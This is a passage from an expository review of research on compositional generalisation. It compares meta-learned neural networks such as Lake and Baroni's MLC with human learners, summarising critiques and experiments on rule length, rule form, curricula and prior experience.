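Shuffling makes the "add jump" test less strict, however. It puts "jump", usually with another meaning, into all the constructions where the original training data never use it. By chance, a shuffled episode can even pair "jump twice" with JUMP JUMP. The network can't rely on this pairing, because the meanings keep changing, but it does practise using "jump" with "twice". For shuffling in COGS, the researchers also specified which words belonged together as common nouns, proper names or certain types of verb. The low error rates show that the right practice can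 teach a standard network to use a new word like others of its class, but the designers had to identify the class.

MLC's error rate was 100% on the length split of SCAN and on the three COGS tests that require new sentence structures. Its training shuffled words, which produces neither longer sequences nor new structures, so the network never practised on either. According to *ReCOGS* (2023), incidental details of how COGS writes its logical formulas have a large effect on scores, so a failure on COGS may partly reflect the notation rather than a misinterpretation of the sentence.

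### When the method should succeed

Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist who had argued against Fodor and Pylyshyn in the 1980s, says in Scientific American's *New Training Method Helps AI Generalize like People Do* that the result "breaks important ground". Lake and Baroni's model also did better than GPT-4, a much larger model that scored at most 58% on the same ten queries. But Goodale and Mascarenhas object that Lake and Baroni never explain why the training would guarantee systematic behaviour.

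Lake and Baroni say the network can succeed only if a new episode resembles the training episodes. The human test language met this condition, with four colour words, three function words and answers of at most eight circles. A supplementary test also met it, because its rules, though absent from training, were eight-slot patterns of a familiar form. The network scored 99.3% on them. The long SCAN sequences did not meet the condition. The condition explains all these results but doesn't specify how close the resemblance has to be, and Willkomm and colleagues later found failures even where the lengths and rule forms were all within the training range.

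## Testing rules at new lengths, in new forms and in new combinations

A network that answers 95% of queries correctly may have worked out the rules of each miniature language, or it may only be good at the kinds of query that make up most of the test. Two studies in 2026 tried to find out which was true of networks trained with MLC, Lake and Baroni's method of training a network on many miniature languages. In June, Goodale and Mascarenhas re-examined one of the three networks that Lake and Baroni had released. In November, Willkomm and colleagues re-examined all three, along with a transformer and an LSTM that they had trained on the same 100,000 episodes.

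### Three levels of evidence

Willkomm and colleagues distinguish three levels of evidence that a model has learned to compose. Benchmark evidence, the weakest, is accuracy on a fixed set of test items that resemble the training items. Behavioural evidence comes from changing the structure of the items in a controlled way, for example by lengthening an instruction or moving a function word, and checking whether the model still applies the rules in its study examples. Grammar-level evidence, the strongest, would require researchers to extract explicit rules from the model's internal computations and show that they account for its answers. Existing analyses of this sort cover single tasks, such as applying one function, and Willkomm and colleagues did not attempt a grammar-level analysis.

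Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) point out that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument was about representations, whereas most benchmarks measure behaviour. Passing a behavioural test does not show that a model represents the rules, although failing one counts against it. The 2026 experiments could therefore count against the claim that MLC meets Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, but even perfect scores would not have established it.

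### What the 95.2% covers

The transformer that Willkomm and colleagues trained answered 95.2% of 2,000 new queries correctly. The queries came from 200 languages that Lake and Baroni had set aside for checking progress during training. Lake and Baroni counted a language as new if no training language had the same rules, in any order. But a language could count as new simply because it used different words for the same rules, such as "lug" instead of "fep" for tripling.

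Willkomm and colleagues replaced these labels with placeholders and compared the test languages with the training languages. In 178 of the 200 test languages, the three function rules had already occurred together in a training language. Another 21 combined familiar rules in a new way, and only one contained an unfamiliar rule. An earlier paper from the same group, *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (Woydt, Wüst and colleagues, 2025), had counted 179 instead of 178. Most of the test therefore measures whether the network can attach new labels to combinations of rules it has already practised.

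The queries are also mostly easy. About 69% of the training queries have two to four words, and the test queries have nearly the same distribution of lengths. Both the transformer and the LSTM scored above 90% on four types of query, which make up 74% of the test. But when the outermost rule accepted strings of any length on both sides, as "kiki" does, the transformer scored 74.0% and the LSTM 48.9%.

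The networks also scored well below their average on some languages. In one of the 200 languages, each of the five networks got only 37–42% of answers right when the researchers sampled ten answers to each query. In that language, "gazzer" triples whatever comes before it and "fep" doubles it. Several study examples show "gazzer" on its own, but "fep" occurs only once, in an instruction of the form "dax gazzer fep" with six circles of one colour as its answer. Since "gazzer" accounts for three circles, "fep" must double them. Woydt and colleagues found that the network often tripled instead, although that would have given nine circles in the study example.

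They attribute such errors partly to MLC going straight from the study examples to an answer, with no step in which it could test a guess about "fep" against the example. They recommend models that can check and revise the rules they have inferred.

### Longer instructions

In their first behavioural test, Willkomm and colleagues kept the study examples the same and varied the length of the queries, using only lengths that had occurred in training. As queries grew from two words to eight, the transformer's accuracy fell from 98.4% to 64.5%, and the LSTM's from 98.5% to 10.5%. Both networks still reproduced at least 99% of the study examples, so they could still look them up.

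The transformer got 99% of queries right when both the query and its answer had two symbols, but 58% when both had eight. Exact match is harsher on longer answers, but this explains little of the fall. If the transformer had made independent errors at the same rate on every answer symbol, it would have got about 96% of the eight-symbol answers right.

Longer instructions usually contain more rules, so the researchers also tested strings of colour words with no function words. The correct answer is one circle for each word, in order. The transformer got 98.8% right when a single colour word was repeated eight times, but 64.0% when the eight words were a mixture. At nine words it got almost none right, even though the task had not changed.

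Another test used one swapping rule, like the rule for "kiki", in seven-word instructions. The transformer got 74–78% of instructions right when either side of the swapping word was a single word, as in "dax kiki wif lug zup dax wif", but only 36–51% when both sides had more than one word, as in "dax wif lug kiki zup dax wif". The rule works the same way however long the two strings are, so a learner that had inferred it should have no trouble with the second instruction beyond keeping track of the words.

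The longest instruction in training had eight words. Accuracy fell to 16.3% on nine-word instructions and below 1% on longer ones, even though none of these answers had more than eight circles. The transformer was also almost unable to produce answers with more than eight circles. When the researchers supplied the first eight circles of a longer answer, it gave a probability of at least 0.98 to stopping there. It had apparently learned that no answer has more than eight circles.

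The transformer also failed with more study examples. With the usual 14, it got about 90% of queries right in newly generated languages. With 40, it got 2% right and could reproduce only 4% of the study examples themselves. The extra examples made its input much longer than any input in training. A larger network would probably not solve these problems, since doubling the transformer's width added only 2.1 percentage points to its score on the released test.

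### Rules in unfamiliar forms

In MLC's training languages, the function word always comes after its first argument and takes one or two arguments, every argument appears in the output, and the output refers to the arguments between two and eight times. Willkomm and colleagues changed one of these properties at a time and showed the new rule in the study examples about as often as a familiar one. The table gives the transformer's percentage accuracy on the study examples and on new queries. The examples use the earlier vocabulary, in which "dax" means RED, "wif" GREEN and "lug" BLUE.

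| Rule | Example | Study examples | New queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar form, one argument | dax fep → RED RED RED | 100 | 94 |
| Familiar parts in a new pairing | described below | 100 | 95 |
| Function word first, one argument | fep dax → RED RED RED | 91 | 45 |
| Function word first, two arguments | fep dax wif → GREEN RED | 69 | 13 |
| Three arguments | dax fep wif lug → BLUE RED GREEN | 100 | 34 |
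| Second argument ignored | dax fep wif → RED RED | 100 | 31 |
| Argument repeated once | dax fep → RED | 38 | 6 |

The second row is a control. Some output patterns with seven slots, such as "first, second, second, second, first, first, second", had appeared in training only with rules that accept strings as arguments. The researchers paired 19 of these patterns with a rule that accepts only single colour words. The network scored 95% on these new pairings and 96% on 19 pairings from training.

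The control shows that a rule does not have to be an exact copy of a training rule. But study examples of the new pairings look just like examples the network has practised on. A seven-slot rule leaves almost no room for a longer string in an eight-circle answer, so it nearly always acts on single colour words, whether or not the grammar lets it accept strings. Lake and Baroni's test of unfamiliar rules also applied long output patterns to single colour words, and gave similar results.

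A network could handle all these cases by copying a similar study example and replacing its colours, but this shortcut would fail on an unfamiliar shape. Willkomm and colleagues conclude that the networks recombine familiar structures and do not infer rules. They acknowledge that some rows of the table don't isolate this problem, because a network that cannot reproduce the study examples has failed before it has to generalise. The rules with three arguments or an ignored argument are better evidence, since the network reproduced all their study examples but still got about two thirds of the new queries wrong.

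When a query was a function word followed by one colour word, such as "fep wif", 87% of the transformer's answers had some colour for "fep" and then GREEN. (The 45% in the table includes longer queries.) The network was treating "fep" as another colour word. MLC's usual training includes deliberate errors of this type, but the released network trained only on correct answers made the same mistake 90% of the time.

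A colour word could also mean two circles, which the training languages did not allow. For example, "dax" might mean BLUE YELLOW and appear only inside longer study examples. The transformer reproduced all 14 study examples in 328 of 1,000 such episodes, but it always answered the query "dax" with a single circle. No meaning of "dax" fits both the study examples and that answer.

### Two rules in a chain

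The failures with unfamiliar forms might be put down to a lack of practice. In their last test, Willkomm and colleagues therefore used only familiar rules and lengths. The rule f reverses the outputs of its two sides, and g keeps them in order:

⟦x₁ f x₂⟧ → ⟦x₂⟧⟦x₁⟧

⟦x₁ g x₂⟧ → ⟦x₁⟧⟦x₂⟧

If an instruction contains both f and g, the answer can depend on which rule acts on the whole instruction. In these grammars, it is the rule listed earlier. The network never sees the list, but the study examples show the order. If "dax f wif g lug" gives GREEN BLUE RED, then f must have swapped "dax" with the whole of "wif g lug". If g had acted on the whole instruction, the answer would have been GREEN RED BLUE.

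The study examples showed f and g separately and together in both orders. The researchers listed every grammar of the training type that fitted the 14 examples and confirmed that all these grammars gave the same answers to the queries. They then tested the chain fgf and two shorter queries that break it into steps. In the table, "zup" means YELLOW and f comes first in the rule list.

| Query | Correct answer | Transformer correct |
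|---|---|---|
| Inner step: dax f wif g lug | GREEN BLUE RED | 100% |
| Outer step: wif lug dax f zup | YELLOW GREEN BLUE RED | 98.8% |
| Whole chain: dax f wif g lug f zup | YELLOW GREEN BLUE RED | 0% |

The outer step replaces the inner instruction with colour words for that instruction's correct output, so it has the same answer as the whole chain. The transformer got 98.8% of the outer steps right but none of the 5,000 chains. For 80.5% of the chains, it gave a complete reversal, in this case YELLOW BLUE GREEN RED, which would be correct if g reversed its arguments too.

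The chain is unambiguous, at least for a learner that has noticed that f takes precedence over g. Splitting the instruction at the second f puts YELLOW before GREEN BLUE RED, and splitting it at the first f puts RED after YELLOW GREEN BLUE, so both give YELLOW GREEN BLUE RED.

The transformer got every fff query of the same length right, so length doesn't explain the errors either. When g came first in the rule list, it got both steps of the chain gfg right every time but the whole chain right only 2.6% of the time. These two chains were its worst cases. On the other three-step chains that mixed f and g, its accuracy ranged from 26.1% to 98.8%, depending on the chain and the order of the rules.

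Willkomm and colleagues trained each of their own networks only once, so one unlucky run could have produced an odd result. But the three released networks showed the same pattern, including the one trained only on correct answers, so neither a single bad run nor the deliberate errors in MLC's training can explain it. The LSTM got both steps right in only 6.9% of fgf cases, so its failure on the whole chain is not very informative.

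### One hundred instructions from the human test's language

Willkomm and colleagues built new languages for their tests, while Goodale and Mascarenhas kept the language and 14 study examples that Lake and Baroni had given to people. They used Lake and Baroni's code to generate 100 other queries and tried every assignment of words to colours. They chose the released network trained only on correct answers because it was the most accurate.

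The network got 51 of the 100 queries right under every assignment and 25 wrong under every assignment, so for about three quarters of the queries the result depended only on the structure of the instruction. On the other 24, its success depended on which words and colours were used. Lake and Baroni's ten queries happened to contain mostly structures that the network could handle, so the average score on those ten did not reflect its failures on other structures.

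One of the partly solved queries is "dax blicket zup kiki zup fep", whose answer is YELLOW YELLOW YELLOW RED YELLOW RED. It differs by one word from Lake and Baroni's "zup blicket zup kiki zup fep", which is a weak test of order because its answer is six yellow circles. The network gave the intended answer to the new query in 46% of the assignments. Another 24% of its answers fitted a different grouping of the words, and the remaining 30% fitted no possible grouping.

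Its accuracy also depended on which colour belonged to "zup", the word that appears only on its own in the study examples. Accuracy was 62% when that colour was green and 16% when it was yellow, although colours are arbitrary labels in this task. Goodale and Mascarenhas compare this to an English speaker who understands a sentence with "sofa" but not the same sentence with "chesterfield".

Brenden Lake suggested in correspondence that the fixed order of the study examples might have caused the network's errors. When Goodale and Mascarenhas shuffled the examples, the share of intended answers rose from 46% to 64%, but it still ranged from 41% for yellow to 76% for red. The network's sensitivity to order is itself unsystematic, because the order carries no information about the rules.

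Another experiment changed the meaning of "fep" from "repeat three times" to "repeat n times". The network had trained on rules with outputs of two to eight circles, and it failed when n was one or nine. It even failed to reproduce study examples of the new rule, where it only had to copy the answer.

The tests by Willkomm and colleagues suggest that the failures at one and nine had different causes. An answer of nine circles is longer than the network will produce, even if it has inferred the rule correctly. The network can produce a single circle, though, since that is the answer for every colour word. For a rule that outputs its argument once, the transformers in the November study usually repeated the colour twice. They seem to have learned that a function word always makes the output longer, and they followed this assumption even when the study examples contradicted it.

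Goodale and Mascarenhas also found that accuracy declined as n rose from two to eight. Some of this decline may be due to the limit on answer length, because many of their queries combined "fep" with other function words. If "fep" means "repeat six times", the answer to "zup blicket wif kiki dax fep" has nine circles. When Willkomm and colleagues applied a rule only once to single colour words, accuracy stayed between 94% and 99% for outputs of two to eight circles.

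In a final experiment, Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a new network on rules whose outputs had fewer or more than four circles, but never exactly four. The network could not reliably repeat a colour four times. They expect that people would fill this gap without difficulty. Training on equal numbers of rules of every length did not help, and the resulting network struggled to generalise at all.

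### Which failures Lake and Baroni had predicted

Lake and Baroni stated in 2023 that MLC requires new episodes to resemble the training episodes. They add in the *Supplementary Information* that the network must be optimised for the kinds of generalisation it will need to make. These limits cover the collapse beyond eight words or circles, the failures at one and nine repetitions, and the low scores on rules with a moved function word or a third argument. They also cover the gap at length four, since the new network had no practice with outputs of that length. Such failures show how narrow the method's range is, but they don't contradict Lake and Baroni's claims for it. Willkomm and colleagues accept this for the failures on long sequences and unfamiliar rule forms.

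The statements do not so easily explain the decline between two and eight words, the difficulty with two long arguments or the failure on fgf, because the lengths and rules in these cases were within the training range. The same applies to the 25 queries that the network always got wrong. The human test's language was supposed to be one the network could handle, and Lake and Baroni said it could cope with queries that were new relative to the study examples, as these were.

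Rarity in training does not by itself predict where MLC networks fail. Long queries were within the training range but rare. Only 8% of training queries had six or more words, and about three quarters applied no more than one function word, so the networks had little practice with long chains. But rules with eight-circle outputs were even rarer, at 0.2% of the training items, and the networks got at least 94% of queries with such rules right. They do better when a query fits one demonstrated pattern, however rare, than when they have to use the output of one rule as the input of another.

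The failure on fgf is also the most damaging for the claim that MLC produces systematic behaviour. Lake and Baroni had set productivity aside as a separate problem that MLC had not solved on the benchmarks. But length does not explain this failure, because the chain is no longer than the training instructions, and the network can carry out each of its steps.

### The missing human comparison

None of these tests has a human baseline. Lake and Baroni claimed that MLC's behaviour was human-like, and people also departed from the grammar in about a fifth of their answers. The longest query given to people had six words, so their accuracy on eight-word queries is unknown. If it were near 65%, the transformer's decline with length would support MLC as a model of human behaviour.

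People might also solve "dax f wif g lug" and "wif lug dax f zup" but get the whole chain wrong, perhaps by losing track of which rule came first. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would not repeat the network's errors on their items, but they did not test this. They argue that the burden of testing it falls on those who claim that the challenge has been met. Willkomm and colleagues say that their results do not refute MLC as an account of how people learn.

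A human baseline would matter less for some of the other failures. People make mistakes on long instructions, but it would be surprising if they found yellow much harder than green, did worse with 40 study examples than with 14, or could not copy an answer shown on the screen.

Lake and Baroni do not appear to have published a reply to either study. The nearest thing is an earlier defence of the general approach by Irie and Lake (2024), *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice*. They argue that neural networks have failed classic tests partly because ordinary training neither rewards the desired ability nor lets them practise it. Training on one fixed body of data does not directly reward a network for combining known parts in new ways, whereas each episode of meta-learning does.

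On this view, more practice with chains would fix the failure on fgf. Willkomm and colleagues expect that such practice would make one more structure familiar without enabling the network to work out the next one. They support this with a study of visual grids, in which removing practice on two-step combinations sharply reduced accuracy on three-step ones. They propose training MLC on a wider range of languages and then repeating their tests. If the network still fails on longer or differently ordered chains after practising fgf, the wider training will not have taught it to work out unfamiliar structures.

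## Prior experience and the choice of training examples

Whether more practice would help an MLC network depends on what it practises, and something similar is true of people. Lake and Baroni's learners saw fourteen study examples during the test, but the network had already worked through 100,000 training episodes, and the human participants had used language all their lives. Several researchers have varied this prior experience, while others have kept the number of examples fixed and changed which ones the learner sees and in what order.

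### Which examples, and in what order

Dekker, Otto and Summerfield (2022), in *Curriculum learning for human compositional generalization*, asked people to drag a pirate to a place in a circular arena. The cue for each place was a coloured shape, such as a red crab. Five colours and five shapes made 25 cues. In the grid version, one feature determined the horizontal position and the other the vertical. In the polar version, one determined the distance from the centre and the other the angle. Nobody told participants these rules. In each of 14 blocks, they received feedback on the same nine cues and then responded to the other 16 without feedback.

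The nine training cues could be aligned or misaligned. Aligned cues included every shape in one colour and one shape in every colour. In the grid version, these cues filled one row and one column. Misaligned cues lay on the two diagonals, so colour and shape changed together. A second experiment used only aligned cues but varied their order. Some participants saw one line of cues and then the other (blocked), while others saw all nine in random order (interleaved).

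Dekker and colleagues tested whether each person's answers to the 16 new cues were better explained by aiming at the correct place with some error or by choosing places at random. They counted a person as a generaliser if the first explanation fitted better on average over the second half of the experiment. The table gives the percentage of generalisers among people and two types of network.

| Version and training cues | People | Standard network | Gated network |
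|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, aligned | 73 | 0 | 83 |
| Grid, misaligned | 34 | 39 | 52 |
| Polar, aligned | 84 | 0 | 90 |
| Polar, misaligned | 70 | 0 | 14 |
| Grid, blocked | 81 | 2 | 81 |
| Grid, interleaved | 60 | 0 | 75 |
| Polar, blocked | 92 | 21 | 84 |
| Polar, interleaved | 80 | 23 | 72 |

In the grid version, people did clearly better with aligned cues and with blocked ones. In the polar version, the differences in these percentages fell just short of significance, although the average scores favoured the same arrangements.

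These figures leave out 127 of the 605 participants, who did not learn the nine training places well enough. Among the rest, 72% generalised, compared with 11% of the standard networks. Counting the excluded participants as failures would lower the human figure to 57%, still far above the networks' 11%. On the misaligned grid, however, the standard networks did at least as well as people. Dekker and colleagues write that people had the higher average score in every condition of that experiment, but in their table the networks have the higher average on this grid.

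The standard networks learned all the training places and failed only on the new cues. They could move the pirate horizontally or vertically, rotate it about the centre, or move it outwards, and many combinations of these movements reach the same nine places. Suppose that red means two steps right of the centre and blue four, while a crab means one step up and a star three. A learner sees the places for the red crab, the blue crab and the red star. If it has learned horizontal and vertical steps, it will correctly put the blue star four steps right and three up. If it has learned changes in distance and angle instead, it can fit the same three places exactly, but adding the changes for "blue" and "star" puts the blue star 3.8 steps up. The three examples therefore give the learner no reason to prefer either method.

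Dekker and colleagues added a gate to the network between each feature of the cue and each type of movement. The gates start closed. The network compares each trial with earlier ones in the block, giving recent trials more weight, and gradually opens the gate between a feature and a movement that change together. Along a row of the grid, colour and horizontal position change while shape stays the same, so the gate from colour to horizontal movement opens and the gate from shape to horizontal movement does not. When trials come in random order, colour and shape often change at once, so it is harder to tell which one mattered.

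With this change, the network generalised about as often as people in most conditions, and its average scores were higher with aligned and blocked cues. It did much worse than people on misaligned polar cues. The researchers suggest that people may learn from such examples in other ways, perhaps by remembering individual trials. They add that people could be noticing which things stay the same together, since the experiment can't distinguish this from noticing which things change together.

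Prior expectations and the choice of examples both affected the result. Before the main task, the researchers asked participants to arrange the 25 cues by similarity, and 266 of 476 made a grid. These people did better on the grid version than the other participants, but they still benefited from aligned and blocked cues.

### Learning in the weights and from context

The gated network has a mechanism for learning from order, but Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025), in *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks*, reproduced the same effect in a transformer without one. They distinguish in-weight learning, in which a network changes its connection weights a little after each error, from in-context learning, in which it leaves them unchanged and works out the answer from study examples in the input, as an MLC network does.

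Their version of the pirate task used coloured animals and pairs of coordinates. A transformer trained from scratch learned the nine study examples but failed on the 16 new cues. It learned the study examples better when they were interleaved, because with blocked examples, training on the second line overwrote what it had learned about the first (catastrophic forgetting).

The researchers then used meta-learning to train a transformer on 12,000 tasks of this kind, all with blocked examples. Given nine blocked examples of a new task, it placed the unseen cues almost perfectly without changing its weights. Like people, it generalised to new combinations and did worse when the examples were interleaved.

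In an earlier experiment on sorting items into two categories, people learned better from blocked examples when a simple rule, such as "short lines belong in A", separated the categories, and better from interleaved examples when they had to weigh two features together. Russin and colleagues reproduced both effects with one transformer that could learn both in context and by changing its weights. When a simple rule applied, in-context learning succeeded, so the network made few errors and its weights hardly changed. Without such a rule, in-context learning failed, the resulting errors changed the weights, and blocked training caused forgetting.

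The same account explains a trade-off between learning quickly and remembering later. People who have to keep more in mind while learning make more errors at first but retain more afterwards. When the researchers randomly blocked the transformer's access to some of the study examples, it also learned more slowly and made more errors. Those errors led to larger changes in its weights, and it later gave more correct answers when the examples were not in its input.

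The blocking advantage, however, came from the training tasks. All 12,000 were blocked, and Russin and colleagues confirmed that the order used in meta-learning determines whether the advantage appears. A network can therefore acquire a human-like sensitivity to order from its experience, but this doesn't explain why people have it. Better evidence for that comes from two older language models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which received the nine examples as text. Both generalised well and did better with blocked examples, although nobody had trained them on this task. Russin and colleagues speculate that people tend to write about related things one after another, and that the models learned this pattern from their training text.

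Russin and colleagues also rotated the grid by 45 degrees, so that a change in either colour or animal altered both coordinates. The meta-learned network and both language models did badly on this version, which the researchers describe as having no simple rule. However, each coordinate is still the sum of one contribution from the colour and one from the animal, so a learner that added them could work out the location for every new cue. The network did better on this version when the examples were interleaved, which predicts that people would too. The original experiment did not test this prediction.

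Other studies suggest that the resemblance between people and transformers has limits. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2025), in *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, trained 530 people and a set of transformers to respond to queries using a rule. Varied examples encouraged both groups to apply the rule to new queries, while repeated examples encouraged them to recall past answers. But according to the preprint, *Do humans learn like transformer networks?*, only people benefited from seeing the most varied examples early in training.

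Order can also change what people learn, not only how well they learn it. *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition* (Zhao, Lucas and Bramley, 2023) reports four experiments with 570 people, in which participants who saw the same evidence in different orders arrived at different concepts. The paper explains this with a model in which people store an early idea and build later ones from it. Experimenters often shuffle the study examples separately for each participant to be fair, so their results may average over people who have learned different things.

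### Practising the parts or practising the joins

If a network fails to combine rules because it has never learned them separately, teaching it each rule beforehand should help. Ito, Klinger and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional generalization through abstract representations in human and artificial neural networks*, tested this with a task that combines a logic rule, a sensory rule and a motor rule. For example, "both", "red" and "left index" together mean that the participant should press with the left index finger if both stimuli are red. There are four rules of each type, which gives 64 combinations.

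Adults practised four combinations that together included every rule once. They then got 84.2% of trials right on the other 60 combinations, where chance is 25%, compared with 87.7% on the practised ones. They did slightly better on new combinations that shared two rules with a practised one (84.9%) than on those that shared one (83.5%).

The researchers trained a small network on four combinations in the same way, after different kinds of pretraining. Pretraining on single rules taught it, for example, to respond to the "left index" rule with the left index finger. Pretraining on pairs taught it to join two rules, such as a sensory rule and a motor rule. The table gives the network's accuracy (%) before it had seen any three-rule task and its accuracy on new combinations after it had practised four.

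| Pretraining | Before any three-rule task | After practising four combinations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.3 | 28.8 |
| Single rules | 31.5 | 58.0 |
| Pairs of rules | 70.6 | 86.8 |
| Single rules and pairs | 92.2 | – |

Pretraining on single rules helped the network, but it matched people only after pretraining on pairs of rules. The order of the rows is partly expected, since learning a pair also involves learning its two rules. Ito and colleagues designed both kinds of pretraining from their knowledge of the task. People didn't need pretraining because they already knew what "both", "red" and "left index finger" meant, whereas each rule was at first an arbitrary on/off input to the network.

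To check whether pretraining helped only by giving the network more data, the researchers counted all the training examples, including those used in pretraining. A network without pretraining also learned to generalise after training on 60 of the 64 combinations, scoring 96.0% on the remaining four, but it needed up to 4.23 times as many examples in total as the pretrained network.

Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *Compositional-ARC* when they applied MLC to pictures. Their puzzles use a ten-by-ten grid of coloured cells. In one episode, L-shaped objects move down one cell, green objects flip horizontally, and an object next to a particular grey one grows upwards. A green L-shaped object should therefore both move and flip. The study examples include two of each transformation alone and two of each pair of transformations. The query shows an object that meets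 all three conditions, so the network must apply all three transformations at once.

A transformer with 5.7 million weights practised on 82,908 such episodes and was then tested on sets of three transformations that had not occurred together in training. Averaged over four ways of dividing the data, it got 86.7% of the output grids exactly right. The researchers then removed parts of its training and study examples:

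| Removed | Exact match, % (± standard deviation across the four divisions) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.7 ± 6.0 |
| Practice in copying the study examples | 69.1 ± 9.2 |
| Examples of single transformations | 75.3 ± 13.0 |
| Examples of two transformations combined | 21.0 ± 19.1 |

Accuracy fell by about three quarters when the network had no examples of two transformations combined, but the network still did fairly well without examples of single transformations. The pairs contain more information because a learner can work out all three single transformations from them, whereas the single examples don't show how transformations combine. For example, if green L-shaped objects move and flip, and L-shaped objects beside the grey one move and grow, then moving must go with the L shape.

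However, the network could have learned how to combine them from its training queries, which always required three transformations. After practising on thousands of these queries, it still could not combine three new transformations from single examples alone. Willkomm and colleagues cite this result on visual grids to support their view of MLC. The result warrants some caution because it depended heavily on which transformations the researchers held back, as its large standard deviation shows. Mondorf and colleagues compare their network with other models but not with people, so nobody knows how people would do without the pairs.

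A similar arrangement helps within a single input. In *Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning* (2025), transformers learned to calculate double exponentials, in which one exponential is the exponent of another. Models trained on inputs that showed each single exponential before the double one did better on unseen double exponentials than models trained without this sequence.

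### Regular and irregular languages

The language a learner studies can also be easy or hard to break into parts. *Deep neural networks and humans both benefit from compositional language structure* (Galke, Ram and Raviv, 2024) uses ten miniature languages that groups of people invented while playing a communication game. Each language has labels for 23 scenes in which one of four shapes moves in some direction. In the most regular languages, one part of the label names the shape and another the direction, as in "fest-ii" and "fest-ui". In the least regular, the labels for the same shape moving in two directions may be as different as "kuim" and "goom".

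To measure regularity, the researchers compared every pair of scenes in a language. The difference in meaning between two scenes is the difference between their angles divided by 180, plus 1 if their shapes differ. The difference between their labels is the number of characters that must change, divided by the length of the label. "Muif-i" and "muif-a" differ in one character out of six, or 0.17. The structure score is the correlation between these two sets of differences, and it ranged from 0.09 to 0.85 across the ten languages.

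One hundred people, ten for each language, had learned the labels in an earlier study by watching the scenes, picking the scene that matched a label and producing labels. Galke and colleagues trained 1,000 LSTM networks, 100 for each language, on the same scenes and tasks. They also gave GPT-3.5 the 23 labelled scenes as text. All learners took a memory test on the 23 scenes and a generalisation test on 13 new ones.

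New scenes had no correct label, so the researchers could not use exact match. They checked whether learners gave similar labels to similar scenes, using the same kind of correlation as in the structure score. This generalisation score was higher for more regular languages in people, LSTM networks and GPT-3.5. The networks' labels for new scenes also agreed more with one another and with people's labels when the language was regular. In one fairly regular language, most people and GPT-3.5 called a new scene "muif-i", while an LSTM network called it "muif-a".

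On the memory test, people got 33.3% of labels wrong, the LSTM networks 13.9% and GPT-3.5 7.4%. These error rates don't show which learner has the best memory, because GPT-3.5 only had to copy the right answer from its input and the LSTM networks had 100 rounds of training, while people had to remember the labels after far less practice. In all three groups, wrong answers were closer to the correct label when the language was regular.

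The LSTM networks had no prior language, so the advantage of regular languages doesn't depend on already knowing another language. Lake and Baroni's transformer also trained from scratch and got every query wrong, but Galke and colleagues set an easier problem. A new scene requires only a new pairing of a shape and a direction, and the score gives credit for partly suitable labels. The networks also didn't have to find the parts of a scene, because they received the shape and direction as separate numbers, whereas people had to notice both features in short videos. The researchers chose the format they thought easiest for each learner.

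### Characters drawn by children

Adults also bring years of reading and drawing to Omniglot. The 4.5% error rate that researchers compare with models' error rates comes from adults, who can recognise an unfamiliar letter partly because they have seen so many others. Kosoy, Lake and Tenenbaum (2017), in *One-shot Learning and Classification in Children*, pointed out that the adult data provide no direct evidence of how people acquire this ability, which presumably develops as children learn to draw. They tested children aged three to five on classifying and drawing unfamiliar objects and characters. Their preliminary results suggested at least a weak relationship between the two abilities, independent of age. This would fit with children recognising a character partly by working out how to draw it, but attentive children might simply do better at both tasks.

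Kosoy, Belyi and colleagues (2021), in *The Omniglot Jr. challenge*, then collected Omniglot characters drawn by children aged three to six and trained BPL, the pen-stroke model, on them. They report that it classified characters more accurately and drew more adult-looking letters, but their one-page summary includes no scores.

If BPL learns from children's drawings and still draws like an adult, its skill cannot come only from its training data. BPL starts with assumptions about how strokes form characters, which children may still be learning. Children also have less control of a pencil, so a child might know what a letter should look like and still draw it badly. The study therefore can't show how much of the adult score comes from experience. For this reason, Kosoy and her colleagues set future models the target of reproducing children's mistakes instead. A model that drew like an adult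 after childlike experience would fail this test, even though it would do well on the original Omniglot tasks.

### How limited is the data?

Researchers often describe a learner as working from "limited data" when it has seen only a few study examples. For the meta-learned networks, this leaves out nearly all their experience. In Russin and colleagues' version of the pirate task, there are 120 ways to order five colours, 120 ways to order five animals and two ways to assign colours and animals to the coordinates, which makes 28,800 possible tasks. The network practised on 12,000 tasks, or up to 42% of the total. It had seen none of the test tasks before, so it could not have memorised the answers, but it only had to work out which of 28,800 tasks of a familiar kind applied, and nine examples are enough for that.

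Adults have far more experience in total, but little of it resembles the test. Probably none of Dekker and colleagues' participants had ever dragged a pirate to a place indicated by a coloured crab. They relied on general knowledge, such as the idea that two features can separately control two directions. *Using Compositionality to Learn Many Categories from Few Examples* (Sucholutsky, Zhao and Griffiths, 2024) shows how much people can learn from a few examples with the help of such knowledge. Participants learned to label 22 types of alien from pictures of only four. They had to work out from numerical ratings that "Feature F", for instance, meant the number of arms. They could then use descriptions such as "very similar to Alien 1 but with high Feature E".

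Participants who received the ratings labelled 70% of the aliens correctly, compared with 40% for those who saw the same four pictures and the same descriptions of new aliens without the ratings. The four pictures were therefore a small part of what the first group learned from. They also needed the ratings, the written descriptions, and concepts such as arms and height that they had known since childhood.

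As with the rotated Omniglot characters, whether such practice is fair depends on the purpose of the comparison. Thousands of practice tasks are reasonable if the goal is to build a system that learns new tasks quickly, and the main question is then how different a new task can be before the practice stops helping. But if the goal is to explain how people generalise, the practice needs to resemble something people experience, and solving 100,000 miniature languages does not.

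Researchers therefore have to describe both how much experience a learner has had and how similar it was to the test. They can count every training example a network has seen, as Ito and colleagues did. They can measure the effect of similarity by removing one kind of practice at a time, as Mondorf and colleagues did. Neither method works for adults, because nobody can count or remove their experience. But researchers can measure some of the expectations people bring, as Dekker and colleagues did by asking participants to arrange the cues before the task began. They can also test people of different ages. Galke and colleagues predict that children, like adults, will find regular languages easier, and have registered a study to test this.

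## Comparing models with people beyond average accuracy

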